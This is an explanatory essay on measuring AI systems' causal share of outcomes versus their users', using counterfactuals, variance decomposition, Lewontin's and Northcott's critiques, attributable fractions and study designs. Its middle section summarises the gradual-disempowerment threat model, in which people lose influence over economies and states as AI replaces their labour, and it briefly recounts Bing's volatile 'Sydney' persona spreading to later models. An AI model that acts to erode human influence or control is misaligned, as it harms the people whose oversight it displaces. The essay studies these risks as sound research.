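# Measuring how much of what happens in society is caused by AI systems rather than their users

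## The question and the ideas it rests on

When people work with AI systems, the outcome depends on both, and it is often unclear how much to credit to the system and how much to its user, the person or organisation that directs it. The outcome may be as small as one picture or as large as an election result or a year's economic growth. Statistics, game theory and information theory all offer ways to divide a joint result among its causes, but they give different answers. The question matters partly because of a worry that people could gradually lose influence over their economies and governments, with no single event to mark the loss. If people's share of influence can be measured, tracking it over the years might reveal such a loss.

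A lawsuit in Colorado shows that even a small version of this question is hard to answer. In 2022 Jason Allen made a picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions called prompts. The picture won first place at the Colorado State Fair, as Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* recounts, and Allen applied to register the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief from one side of the case, describes how he worked. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time, about 2,500 in all. He picked one, had the program produce variations on it, picked again, retouched his final choice in Photoshop and enlarged it with upscaling software. The Office was willing to register his own additions if he disclaimed the generated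 image. He declined, and the Office refused the registration.

In the Office's view, Allen supplied ideas, while most of the visible detail came from the model, its training data and the random noise from which Midjourney starts each image. The brief compares him to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and sends back several attempts. Allen argues that the picture reflects his own conception, which he refined more than 600 times. The case was still pending in late May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the copyright and patent offices nor the courts have set a fixed threshold for how much human contribution is enough. The number of prompts would be a poor threshold. In *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns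 AI art*, Brumfiel (2026) reports a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, a cartoon character famous online, which took seven prompts to make.

"Midjourney's share" of Allen's picture could reasonably mean three things, and each gives a different answer. If it means area, Midjourney's share is most of the canvas. If it means what would have happened without each party, Midjourney and Allen each get full credit, because the picture would not exist if either had been absent. If it means who could have changed the result, Allen could reject any image and stop whenever he liked, but according to the Office he had to take each image whole or try again.

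### Causes, counterfactuals and comparison worlds

In the sense most useful here, one thing causes another if the second would have been different had the first been different. What would have happened in that case is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it directly, since Allen either used Midjourney or he didn't. Every causal claim therefore requires some way of estimating it.

The effect of a single move is unusually easy to measure with chess programs, because a computer can play on from the same position any number of times. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measures how much a weak program gains when a much stronger one supplies a few of its moves, as a cheat's hidden helper would. Keren compares two continuations from the same position, one in which the weak program plays its own move and one in which it plays the strong program's move. Both games then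 run to the end with weak play on both sides. The effect of the supplied move is the difference in expected final score, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. How good the move looked when it was played matters only as a predictor of that score.

The effect of help is measured against a specific alternative, called the comparison world. In chess, the obvious choice is the continuation without help. For an AI system at work, the choice is rarely obvious, because the alternative could be no AI at all, last year's model, or a human assistant, and the same system will have a different causal effect against each. A claim like "the AI improved the result by six points" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the comparison.

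The following invented example illustrates the arithmetic of every measure discussed later. A client scores a written report from 0 to 10. A user, an AI system, both, or neither may work on the report.

| | AI does not work | AI works |
|---|---|---|
| User does not work | 0 | 2 |
| User works | 4 | 10 |

Adding the AI when the user is already working raises the score from 4 to 10, an effect of 6. Adding the user when the AI is already working raises it from 2 to 10, an effect of 8. These effects add up to 14, more than the 10 points the two produce together, because both include the interaction, the part of the joint result that neither party produces alone and that is lost if either leaves. Here the interaction is 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 points, perhaps because the user knows which of the AI's findings the client will care about. The effect also depends on the comparison chosen, so if an older model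 would have brought the user to 7, the new model's effect relative to the old one is 3, not 6.

A structural causal model writes such a story down as equations, one for each variable, stating how its causes and chance produce it. Let U be 1 if the user works and 0 if not, let A be the same for the AI, and let N stand for luck, such as the client's mood that day. Then

Score = 4U + 2A + 4UA + N

reproduces the table when N is zero. With the equation in hand one can compute a counterfactual for a single case. Suppose a particular report, with both parties at work, scored 9. The equation gives 10 before luck, so luck must have cost it 1 point. Keep that bad luck, switch the AI off, and the score becomes 4 − 1 = 3. The AI's effect on this one report was 6 points.

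A full model also needs an equation for A, which requires an assumption about what starts the AI. Midjourney produces nothing until somebody types a prompt. If the AI in the example also runs only when the user starts it, then A = U, and removing the user removes the AI too. The user's effect is then the whole 10 points instead of 8, even though the four scores are the same. The effect depends on whether somebody else would start the AI if the user were absent, and no amount of data on finished reports can settle that.

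### Presence, effect and control

Much confusion about AI's role in society comes from running together three quantities.

Presence is how much AI people use, or how much of an output AI produced. "AI wrote half the text" is a measure of presence, and it does not measure what would have happened otherwise. The causal effect is the difference between the outcome with the AI system and the outcome in the comparison world. Control concerns who could have changed the result, whether or not they did.

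Presence can be high while the other two are low. Imagine a clerk who has an AI system write up the minutes of a meeting from notes and a fixed template. The system produces nearly every word, yet the clerk would have typed almost the same words by hand and can correct any of them. (The clerk may have saved an hour, but that is an effect on a different outcome.)

Keren's chess results show that an AI can have a large effect with little presence. The weak programs played at a rating of 1500, roughly a player just past the beginner stage, and the helper at 3190, above the human world champion. White scored 0.515 on average without help, and 0.585 when the helper chose five moves at random points. With a single move from the helper, timed by a rule that weighed the gain from intervening now against the gain from waiting, White scored 0.705. That one move raised White's score by more than twice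 as much as the five random ones, so estimating the helper's influence by counting its moves would rank the two cases in the wrong order. Each average covers a million games, so luck does not explain the gap, though Keren has not yet tested human players. A human cheat, unlike the program in the experiment, could also refuse to play the suggested move, so the helper could have a large effect with little presence and no control.

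A system can have control without the other two. For example, a bank could have an automated check that can block any payment, but whose decisions in a given month all match the ones staff would have made. The check would have written no text and changed no outcome. It could still have blocked any payment that month, and a study of the month's payments would not detect this.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the AI assistant Claude, distinguishes what happens to a user from what the user remains able to do. In its example, someone who wants to protect a forest from development is short of time and asks an AI system to draft a public comment. The draft misstates the person's position, and the person submits it anyway. The outcome goes against the person's values even though the person kept control, since they could have submitted an accurate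 comment at any point. The study also describes users who appear to send AI-written personal messages word for word. In these cases the AI wrote nearly all of the text, though the sender could have changed any line. The conversations alone cannot show what the sender would have written without the AI.

The right to decide and the practical ability to decide can separate, which complicates the idea of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes effective human agency as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and warns that formal authority could outlast it. For example, a minister who signs every regulation an AI system drafts, and no longer employs anyone able to write a different one, still has formal authority. How much control the minister has is harder to determine, and can't be read from an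 organisation chart.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

The best-known reason for wanting these measurements is an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) about why economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately through votes, boycotts and what they choose to buy, but the paper argues that the larger reason is that the systems have needed people in order to run at all. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has a reason to educate them and a limit on how badly it can treat them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy depends on people as both workers and buyers. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which put some limit on the damage.

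AI may come to do people's work and thinking more cheaply. As it does, people are needed less, and their deliberate means of influence weaken too, because a strike does little harm to an employer who doesn't depend on the strikers. Firms and states that hold back from using AI lose out to competitors. Social systems such as the state and the economy also can't be relied on to correct each other. If a government taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, it relieves their poverty, but it no longer depends on their taxes and they now depend on its payments. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, and Kulveit and colleagues believe that this loss could be irreversible. It could happen without any AI system seizing power, and the economy might grow briskly throughout.

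In the scoring example, the client's report currently falls from 10 to 2 if the user walks out, so the client has a strong reason to keep the user content. Suppose the AI improves until it scores 9.5 alone, while the two together still score 10. The user may still write half the words and approve the final version, but the report now loses only half a point if the user leaves. The user has lost nearly all their bargaining power, and counting words would not detect the change. Kulveit and colleagues want to detect roughly this kind of change, with indicators such as an AI share of GDP.

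The closest precedent Kulveit and colleagues offer for their argument is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar revenue and so can be less responsive to its citizens. The parallel is suggestive but incomplete, because such states still need human police, soldiers and administrators. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has yet seen a society that does not rely on human participation, so the most important step in their argument is an extrapolation beyond any recorded case.

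In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the scenario on sociological grounds, objecting that every feedback loop in it makes matters worse and that it treats society as passive. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI differently, and Jedlička sees little reason to expect a uniform slide into a "global and permanent" loss of influence, considering diverging paths, some of them violent, more likely.

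Jedlička's charge of one-way feedback is a little too strong, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and redistribution and argue that both can shift the problem elsewhere. The criticism is fair on organised resistance, about which they say little beyond suggesting that AI-equipped security forces could suppress it. But the historical cases give Jedlička limited support. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and strikes work by withdrawing labour that somebody needs, a form of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Jedlička also accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment. The two papers differ largely over whether people will organise while their cooperation is still valuable, which a good measure of human influence could help to establish.

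### Other candidate causes

An AI system's behaviour has its own causes. Its developer chooses the training data, the corrections applied after training and the standing instructions that rank above a user's requests. Jedlička calls the lasting traces of such early choices "foundational imprints". Governments leave them too. For example, some Chinese models decline politically sensitive questions in a pattern that fits China's content rules. A deployer, a company that builds somebody else's model into its own product, adds further instructions and decides who may use that product.

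The people whose writing and pictures trained a model, including users of earlier models, also influence what it does. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to show a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their exchanges with it, and newspapers wrote about them. Kulveit and colleagues recount that this material entered the training data of later models, and that some models from other companies would act like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. An outcome that seems to be caused by an AI system may therefore be partly due to conversations that users of an earlier system found amusing and shared.

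These causes act largely through the AI system, so we cannot simply add their shares of the outcome to its share. Suppose a developer's rule makes a chatbot refuse a question. The refusal is an effect of the chatbot when compared with a world without the chatbot, and an effect of the rule when compared with a world where the same chatbot lacks the rule. Adding the two effects would count one refusal twice. Control over the refusal is divided differently, since the developer can lift the rule for everyone at once, while the user can only rephrase the question or go elsewhere. Removing any one artist's or photographer's work from an image generator's training data would probably leave Allen's picture much as it is, but removing all of their work would leave no generator to prompt.

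## Dividing variance between AI systems and users

When we remove one cause at a time, the effects may not add up to the whole. In the report example, the AI's 6 points and the user's 8 added up to 14, although the finished report scored only 10. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) gives shares that always add up to 100%, but it divides up the differences between scores in a collection of cases, such as a year's reports, rather than the score of any single report.

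The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. A variance share is the fraction of the variance that the analysis assigns to one cause.

### Main effects and interaction

Suppose the client in the example receives many reports. The user works on half of them and the AI independently works on half, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the reports. The scores 0, 2, 4 and 10 then occur equally often, with a mean of 4. Their squared distances from the mean are 16, 4, 0 and 36, so the total variance is the average of these, 14.

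The next step is to find each cause's main effect, which is its effect averaged over the possible states of the other cause. The average is 7 for reports the user worked on and 1 for the rest. Both are 3 points from the overall mean, so the user's part of the variance is 3² = 9. The average is 6 for reports the AI worked on and 2 for the rest. Both are 2 points from the overall mean, so the AI's part is 2² = 4.

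The remaining unit of variance comes from the interaction. If the two main effects only added together, a report by both parties would score 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. It scores 10, and each of the other three combinations also differs from its predicted score by one point. The user therefore accounts for 9 of the 14 units (64%), the AI for 4 (29%) and the interaction for 1 (7%).

The interaction looks small here, even though it supplied 4 of the 10 points in a joint report, because the main effects have absorbed much of it. The user's average advantage of 6 points is the 4 points the user earns alone plus half of the 4-point bonus, since the AI is present half the time. The user's main effect will therefore change if the AI works more or less often.

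Sobol indices extend this calculation to any number of independent causes. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) describes two versions. The lower index counts only a cause's main effect, and the upper index adds every interaction involving that cause. The AI's lower and upper indices are 29% and 36%, and the user's are 64% and 71%. The upper indices add up to 107% because both include the 7% from the interaction. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, would split that 7% equally between the AI and the user.

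The upper index also has a causal interpretation, based on keeping the user's part in a finished report fixed and redrawing at random whether the AI works on it. Half the time nothing changes. Otherwise the score changes by 2 points if the user was absent and by 6 if the user was present. The average squared change over all redraws is 10, and half of that is 5, the AI's main effect plus the interaction. Gao and Zhao compare this procedure to imagining a twin who grows up in the same environment with a fresh draw of genes. Heritability, the fraction of the variation in a trait associated with genetic differences, is also a variance share, and most of the debate over what such shares mean comes from genetics.

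A cause can affect the outcome in every case and still have no main effect. In one of Gao and Zhao's examples, two causes each take the value +1 or −1 at random, and the outcome is their product. Flipping either cause always reverses the outcome, but each has a main effect of zero, and the interaction accounts for all the variance. Similarly, an AI system that raised every novice's score by 3 points and lowered every expert's by 3 would have no main effect in a group with equal numbers of novices and experts.

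Sobol indices also require the causes to vary independently, which AI use and human effort seldom do. If the user starts the AI every time they work, and it never runs otherwise, every report scores either 0 or 10. Whether the user worked then accounts for all the variance, and so does whether the AI ran. Gao and Zhao handle such cases by taking into account which variable causes which. Their example is a television presenter who reads out a computer model's forecast, where the credit for accuracy belongs to the model. Their extension credits each variable only with variation that doesn't come from its own causes. An AI that always runs when the user works, and only then, has no such variation, so the user would get 100% of the credit and the AI none. Yet switching the AI off while the user kept working would lower the report's score by 6 points.

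### What happens as AI use spreads

If the AI instead works on 95% of the reports, while the user still works on half, the shares of variance change a great deal. This happens even though the AI still adds 2 points to a report without the user and 6 points with the user.

| Reports the AI works on | User's variance | AI's variance | Interaction | Total | AI's share | Fall in average score if the AI disappeared |
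|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.41 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 5.36 | 14% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 29% | 2 |
| 95% | 15.21 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 16.16 | 5% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0% | 4 |

The variance due to the AI is the square of its average effect, 4² = 16, multiplied by the fraction of reports with the AI and the fraction without it. At 95% use, this is 16 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.76. At 100% use, the last factor is zero and the AI's share disappears, because something that is the same in every report cannot account for differences between reports.

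This makes variance share a poor measure of growing dependence. As use rises from 50% to 100%, the loss the client would suffer if the AI disappeared doubles from 2 points to 4, out of an average score that has by then reached 6. Yet the AI's share of variance falls from 29% to zero and the user's rises from 64% to 100%, so anyone who looked only at the shares would conclude that people were regaining influence.

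A low share is also ambiguous, because the AI's share of the variance peaks at about 31%, when the AI works on a third of the reports, and falls if it works on more or fewer. A share of about 5% could mean that the AI works on 95 in 100 reports or on 1 in 75.

The user's share can mislead just as badly. In the earlier illustration of disempowerment, an improved AI scored 9.5 alone and 10 with the user. If that AI works on every report and the user works on half, the user accounts for 100% of the variance, because nothing else varies, even though the user adds only half a point. The total variance falls from 16 to about 0.06, which would give some warning, but converting it into percentages hides the fall.

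Epidemiologists face the same problem. If everyone in a country smoked equally, smoking could not explain why some people there got lung cancer and others did not. Rose's *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* points out that studies within a population will miss a necessary cause if everyone is equally exposed to it, and will find only what makes some people more susceptible. Rose therefore separates the causes of individual cases from the causes of the overall rate. Variance shares within one year concern the differences between cases, while the worry about gradual disempowerment is largely about the overall level.

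### Comparing models, years and experimental groups

Once everybody uses AI, researchers can still compare one model with another. Suppose half the reports use the new model and half use an older one, which scores 1 alone and 7 with the user. The average report scores 6 with the new model and 4 with the old, so the choice of model accounts for a variance of 1 out of a total of 13.5, or 7%. This share measures the effect of the upgrade, not how the reports would score without AI, and it would also fall to zero if everyone switched to the new model.

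Real comparisons of models have the same limit. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) studied more than 250,000 answers from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models. Another model graded each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Among the 20 models with the most answers, average accuracy ranged from 6.5 to 8.8, but differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in the grades. That 9% is not AI's share of responsibility for the accuracy, since AI wrote every answer.

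The shares of variance also depend on which outcome is measured and which cases are chosen. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 models ten versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each combination 100 times. The model accounted for 41% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the prompt for 36%, their interaction for 12% and chance variation between runs for 11%. The model accounted for 51% of the variance in the number of ideas, and the prompt for only 4%.

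The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and no users took part, so the prompt's share can't be read as the user's share. One prompt gave the model a highly creative persona, while others only reordered the instructions or added spelling mistakes. Ten prompts that differed only in their spelling mistakes would probably have given the prompt a much smaller share, and a prompt that asked for exactly five ideas would probably have increased the prompt's share of the variation in the number of ideas. Real users can also narrow the differences between models. *ChatBench* (2025) found that a large gap between two models answering questions alone can become much smaller when people work with them.

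The client can restore the missing variation by pooling reports from a year before the AI arrived with an equal number from a year in which the AI worked on every report. The AI's share then returns to 29%. But that share would include the effects of anything else that changed between the two years, such as better-trained staff or a stricter client. The method also requires records from before adoption, because pooling two years of universal use would again give the AI a share of zero.

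An experiment can restore the variation more cleanly by having people work both with and without AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compares how people perform alone and with AI, and finds that an additive boost from AI accounts for 42.5% of the "reliable signal variance", the variance left after removing random noise. Excluding the noise makes every share larger. It also finds that less able people gain the most, partly because the most able have less room to improve. A sample with a different mix of abilities could therefore produce a different share, even with the same AI.

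### Lewontin's bricklayers

Geneticists have argued over such numbers for half a century. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) is the best-known attack on them. He was responding to the use of heritability figures as a guide to what education or medicine could change.

Lewontin gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one lays bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin argues that when causes interact to produce a single result, we cannot divide the result into amounts due to each cause. A user and an AI system that write separately scored chapters are like the two bricklayers, but when the user chooses a question and the AI system answers it,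 they are more like the bricklayer and the man who prepares the mortar.

We cannot say how many centimetres of a person's height come from genes, but analysis of variance can estimate how much of the variation in height across a population goes with genetic variation. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with another, whose answer depends on which genes and environments are common in that population. Even a trait with 100% heritability could change completely after a simple change in the environment.

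According to Lewontin, we need the norm of reaction to make decisions. This is a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The four scores in the report example are a small table of this kind. We can use them to calculate the variance shares for any mix of cases, but we cannot recover the scores from the shares.

Lewontin also argues against the idea that a cause's variance is the amount that would disappear if that cause stopped varying, as the report example shows. The total variance is 14 when the AI works on half the reports. It falls to 4 if the AI works on none of them but rises to 16 if it works on all of them, even though AI use has stopped varying in both cases. The rise occurs because the AI helps more when the user is there, so using it on every report widens the gap between reports with and without the user.

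Lewontin makes an exception for additive effects, where each cause makes the same difference whatever the other is doing. In that case, analysis of variance can recover how the causes work. Suppose the report score were 4 points for the user plus 2 for the AI. The AI's effect would then be 2 points in every population, but its share of the variance would still depend on how common AI use is, falling from 20% at 50% use to under 5% at 95% use and to zero at universal use.

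### Sober and Northcott on causal strength

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), asked when it makes sense to divide causal responsibility. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, discusses two of Sober's cases. When gravity and electricity both act on a particle, each adds its own acceleration, so we can compare their contributions. We can't do this for a single corn plant's genes and environment, because without either there would be no plant. But across a whole field, we can still ask whether genes or environment account for more of the variation in height. Sober concluded that the sciences have no single way of apportioning responsibility.

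The report example falls between Sober's two cases, since 6 of the 10 points are separable and the other 4 need both the AI and the user. If the AI could do nothing without a prompt and the user could do nothing without the AI, none of the 10 points would be separable, as with the height of the corn plant.

Northcott disagrees with Sober and proposes one definition of causal strength for both physics and biology. The strength of a cause is its effect relative to a stated alternative, a definition that works for a single plant as well as for a field. It also explains Sober's puzzle in which Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty, but Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Holmes's shot makes all the difference to whether Moriarty dies if the alternative is that nobody fires, but no difference if the alternative is that Watson fires.

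Analysis of variance does not compare a cause with a specified alternative, and *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) shows how this can lead to bad decisions. In its invented example, plants grow to an average of 80, 50 or 20 units depending on the fertiliser, and 55, 50 or 45 depending on the breed. The analysis attributes 5,400 units of squared variation to fertiliser and 150 to breed, so fertiliser appears to be 36 times as important. But if the farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilisers, which would raise the average height by 3, or the best breed throughout, which would raise it by 5, the farmer should buy the breed. Fertiliser and breed do not interact in this example, so the problem can arise even when causes do not work jointly.

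Interaction between causes can make the division of variance even more misleading. In another of Northcott's examples, a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant gets a yield of 4. A new greenhouse alone would raise the yield to 6, and a new strain alone would raise it to 8, but the two together would lower it to 2. The new strain is the better purchase. But the old and new strains both average 5 across the two greenhouses, so the strain has a main effect of zero, and anyone who relied on main effects would buy the greenhouse. An office choosing between a better AI system and better training for its staff could make the same mistake if the two worked badly together.

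This second example is a little unfair to careful users of the method. The interaction makes up 80% of the variation in that table, so any statistician should know not to rely on the main effects. Northcott grants that nobody would follow the figures so blindly, but argues that a sound measure of causal strength shouldn't need common sense to correct it. The fertiliser example is more damaging because its analysis contains no such warning sign.

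Northcott also objects that variance measures spread, while people usually care about the level. An AI system that raised every report's score by 3 points would leave the spread unchanged. There are other definitions of causal strength, including an information-based one from Janzing and colleagues, but Northcott's is enough to show that a share of variance differs from an effect. His definition still doesn't provide a way to divide the total between AI systems and users, because effects measured this way can add up to more than the total.

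### The defence of local shares

Lewontin ended by calling the numbers "useless quantities", and several later writers think this went too far. The sociologist Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, accepts most of Lewontin's argument but argues that a figure for one population is meaningful as long as people read it as describing only that population. The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended causal readings of heritability at greater length, and Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, draws on his work to defend the same position.

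Egeland's main point is that a local result can still be causal. We can know that sugar causes diabetes under ordinary conditions without studying its effect under every possible condition. We also don't need to know the mechanism to know that a third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ, and much about how it does so is unknown. Evidence is needed to show whether a result also holds elsewhere, and Egeland notes that studies in several countries have found high heritability for general intelligence.

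Lewontin and Egeland disagree partly about what counts as causal knowledge. Lewontin wants to know how genes and environment produce a trait across the whole range of conditions, while Egeland asks only whether genetic differences cause differences in the trait within the population being studied. Egeland has the stronger argument on that narrower question. If a lottery decides which reports the AI works on, a 29% share of the variance reflects the AI's causal influence on those reports, even if the share is only 5% in another population.

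The defence needs more care without a lottery. Egeland recounts a thought experiment in which a society denies schooling to red-haired children. Genes for red hair would then predict low test scores, even though discrimination causes the low scores. Similarly, if the most diligent users adopt an AI system first, their reports will score higher partly because of their diligence, but a simple analysis would credit the AI. Egeland largely sets such cases aside and argues that large interactions between genes and environment have rarely been replicated. That argument doesn't carry over to AI, because the gain from using it already appears to depend on the user's ability.

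Applying a figure from one population to another is also riskier with AI than with genes. Bourrat argues in *Heritability, causal influence and locality* that the problem of local results comes at least partly from unstable relationships, which break down when background conditions change. Lewontin observed that the distribution of genes in a population takes longer than a generation to change. A workplace can go from occasional to universal AI use within a few years, and the AI system itself may be replaced several times in that period.

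The defence does show that variance shares are useful when the differences between people matter. Suppose half the pupils in a class are given an AI system at random, and the AI accounts for 29% of the variance in their essay marks. The teacher learns that the marks partly reflect who had the AI, which is a good reason not to rank pupils by them. If the school then gives the system to everyone, the share correctly falls to zero, because having the AI no longer distinguishes one pupil from another. To find out whether the pupils could still write without the AI, the teacher would have to set an essay without it.

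## Comparing the world with and without the AI

If the teacher also set an essay without the AI, they could compare essays written with and without it, instead of dividing up the differences among essays all written with it. Most evidence about the effects of AI comes from some version of this comparison.

Statisticians define a causal effect using potential outcomes, the results a single case would have under each condition. Suppose the user works on a report. Let Y(1) be the report's score if the AI also works on it, and Y(0) its score if the AI does not. The AI's effect on that report is Y(1) − Y(0), which in the example is 10 − 4 = 6 points. Because the client receives only one version of a report, researchers usually estimate an average effect by comparing a group of cases that had the AI with a similar group that did not.

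Unlike a variance share, this effect does not shrink as AI use spreads. But it is harder to estimate once everyone uses the AI, because there are no reports without the AI left to compare against.

### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Dividing these effects by the total does not give shares that sum to 100%. The AI's 6 points out of 10 become 60% and the user's 8 become 80%, which add up to 140% because both effects include the 4-point interaction.

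The shares can also add up to less than 100%. In the earlier illustration, the improved AI scores 9.5 alone and 10 with the user, who still scores 4 alone. Removing the AI lowers the score by 6 points and removing the user lowers it by half a point, so their shares are 60% and 5%. The missing 35% is work that either could have done, so it stays in the report when only one of them is removed.

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with the population attributable fraction, the fraction of disease that would not occur if a given risk were absent. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, give this formula for a risk that people either have or lack:

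Attributable fraction = P(RR − 1) / (1 + P(RR − 1))

Here P is the fraction of people exposed to the risk, and RR is how many times as likely the disease is among them as among unexposed people. Suppose smoking makes a disease 11 times as likely. If 30% of people smoke, the attributable fraction is 75%. If everyone smokes, it is about 91%, even though smoking then accounts for none of the variance in disease between people.

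Plass and colleagues attribute 56% of heart disease in the European Union in 2019 to diet, 56% to high blood pressure, 48% to high LDL cholesterol and 27% to tobacco. With seven other risks, the total is 269%. One reason the total exceeds 100% is interaction, since a heart attack that needed both smoking and inactivity counts under each. Another is that some risks act through others. A poor diet can raise blood pressure, so the same heart attack can count under both. Similarly, one refusal by a chatbot can count as an effect of both the chatbot and its developer's rule.

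Plass and colleagues combine the fractions by multiplying the parts each risk leaves unexplained and subtracting the product from 1. For heart disease this gives about 97%. But the formula assumes the risks act independently. In the report example it gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%, although removing both the user and the AI would lose 100% of the score.

Another approach is to list the interactions separately. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the fractions for five causes of death from oesophageal cancer add up to 115.8%. With the interactions listed separately, the five causes acting alone account for 41.9%, their interactions for 32.7% and other causes for 25.4%. The report's 10 points would similarly divide into 4 for the user, 2 for the AI and 4 for the interaction. These figures add up to the total, but they don't show how much of the interaction to attribute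 to each party.

A total above 100% is not a problem if the aim is prevention. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* describes multiple causes as an opportunity, since they give health services more than one way to prevent a case. The client can likewise plan for losing either the AI or the user. It would be a mistake to read the AI's 60% as leaving only 40% of the report for the user.

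### Choosing the comparison world

An attributable fraction also depends on what "absent" means. For smoking, epidemiologists compare the present with a world where nobody smokes. Nobody can live with zero blood pressure, so they use a healthy systolic pressure of about 120 instead. For air pollution, the choice is disputed. Plass and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 1,800 to 18,000 deaths from fine particles in five Nordic countries. The estimates used the same pollution and health data and differed only in the assumed relationship between exposure and death, including the level below which pollution does no harm.

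The AI's effect on the report likewise depends on what it is compared with. Compared with using no AI, the effect is 6 points. If the user would otherwise have used an older model and scored 8, the effect is 2 points, and if a skilled colleague would have helped them reach 10, it is zero. The finished report and the number of words the AI wrote are the same in every case.

The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone considering an upgrade needs to compare the new model with the old one. Someone planning for a breakdown needs to know how the user would manage if the AI vanished tomorrow, which may differ from how they would have managed if it had never existed. A user who is out of practice might now score 3 alone instead of 4, so losing the AI would lower their score by 7 points.

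Anyone tracking influence over many years also has to keep the same baseline. Suppose a new model arrives every year and adds half a point to the score. After ten years the AI has added 5 points, but comparing each model only with the previous one never shows an effect larger than half a point. A slow loss of human influence could go unnoticed in the same way.

A world with no AI is a fixed point of comparison, but few real decisions would create it. Plass and colleagues note a similar gap in public health between attributing disease to a risk, which compares the present with an ideal, and health impact assessment, which compares policies that a government might adopt.

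### How studies supply the comparison

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the AI. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in skill, diligence and everything else, so the difference in their results estimates the AI's average effect. The trial compares using the AI with whatever the control group actually does, so if people in that group use a chatbot of their own, the trial measures the advantage of one AI system over another. This estimate also relies on one participant's AI not affecting another participant's results.

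Platforms can run a similar lottery with a holdout group, a small random set of users who do not get a new feature. For example, an email service might offer AI-written replies to 99% of its users and withhold them from 1% for a year. In this comparison world, only those few users lack the feature, and they still receive AI-written emails from other users. The company therefore learns what one user would lose without the feature, but very little about what email would be like if nobody had it.

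A natural experiment uses an event outside the researchers' control that gives AI to some people and not others. AI outages, government bans and product launches can all provide one. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a launch on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a cover letter for a job in one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it.

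From the start, the workers with access sent about 19 applications in each week they were active, compared with 2 for those without. Cui and colleagues therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. If the success rate rose after the launch by 3 percentage points for workers with access and by 1 for those without, the estimated effect of the tool would be 2 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the tool.

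Workers with access to the tool wrote cover letters that shared more keywords with the job posts, a clear and lasting change. Their chance of hearing back from an employer rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2% of the earlier rate. They used the tool for only a minority of their applications, so the estimated effect of using it was larger, about 3.2 percentage points. But the callback result is fragile. It assumes that workers with and without access would have changed equally if the tool had not been introduced, and modest departures from that assumption could explain the result. Cui and colleagues call it only suggestive.

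The comparison world in this study already included AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, and any worker could pay $20 a month to use it. The study therefore estimates the extra effect of a free and convenient tool. The estimate also depends on the assumption that any difference in how GPT-4 affected the two groups had stabilized within a month.

A whole country may have no similar group to compare it with. The synthetic control method builds a substitute from a weighted average of other countries, with weights chosen so that the average closely follows the country's past. Suppose that a mix of 60% Country B and 40% Country C matched Country A's output for years before A introduced AI into its public services. If B's output is later 100 and C's is 110, A's estimated output without the AI is 104. If A's actual output is 107, the estimated effect of the AI is 3.

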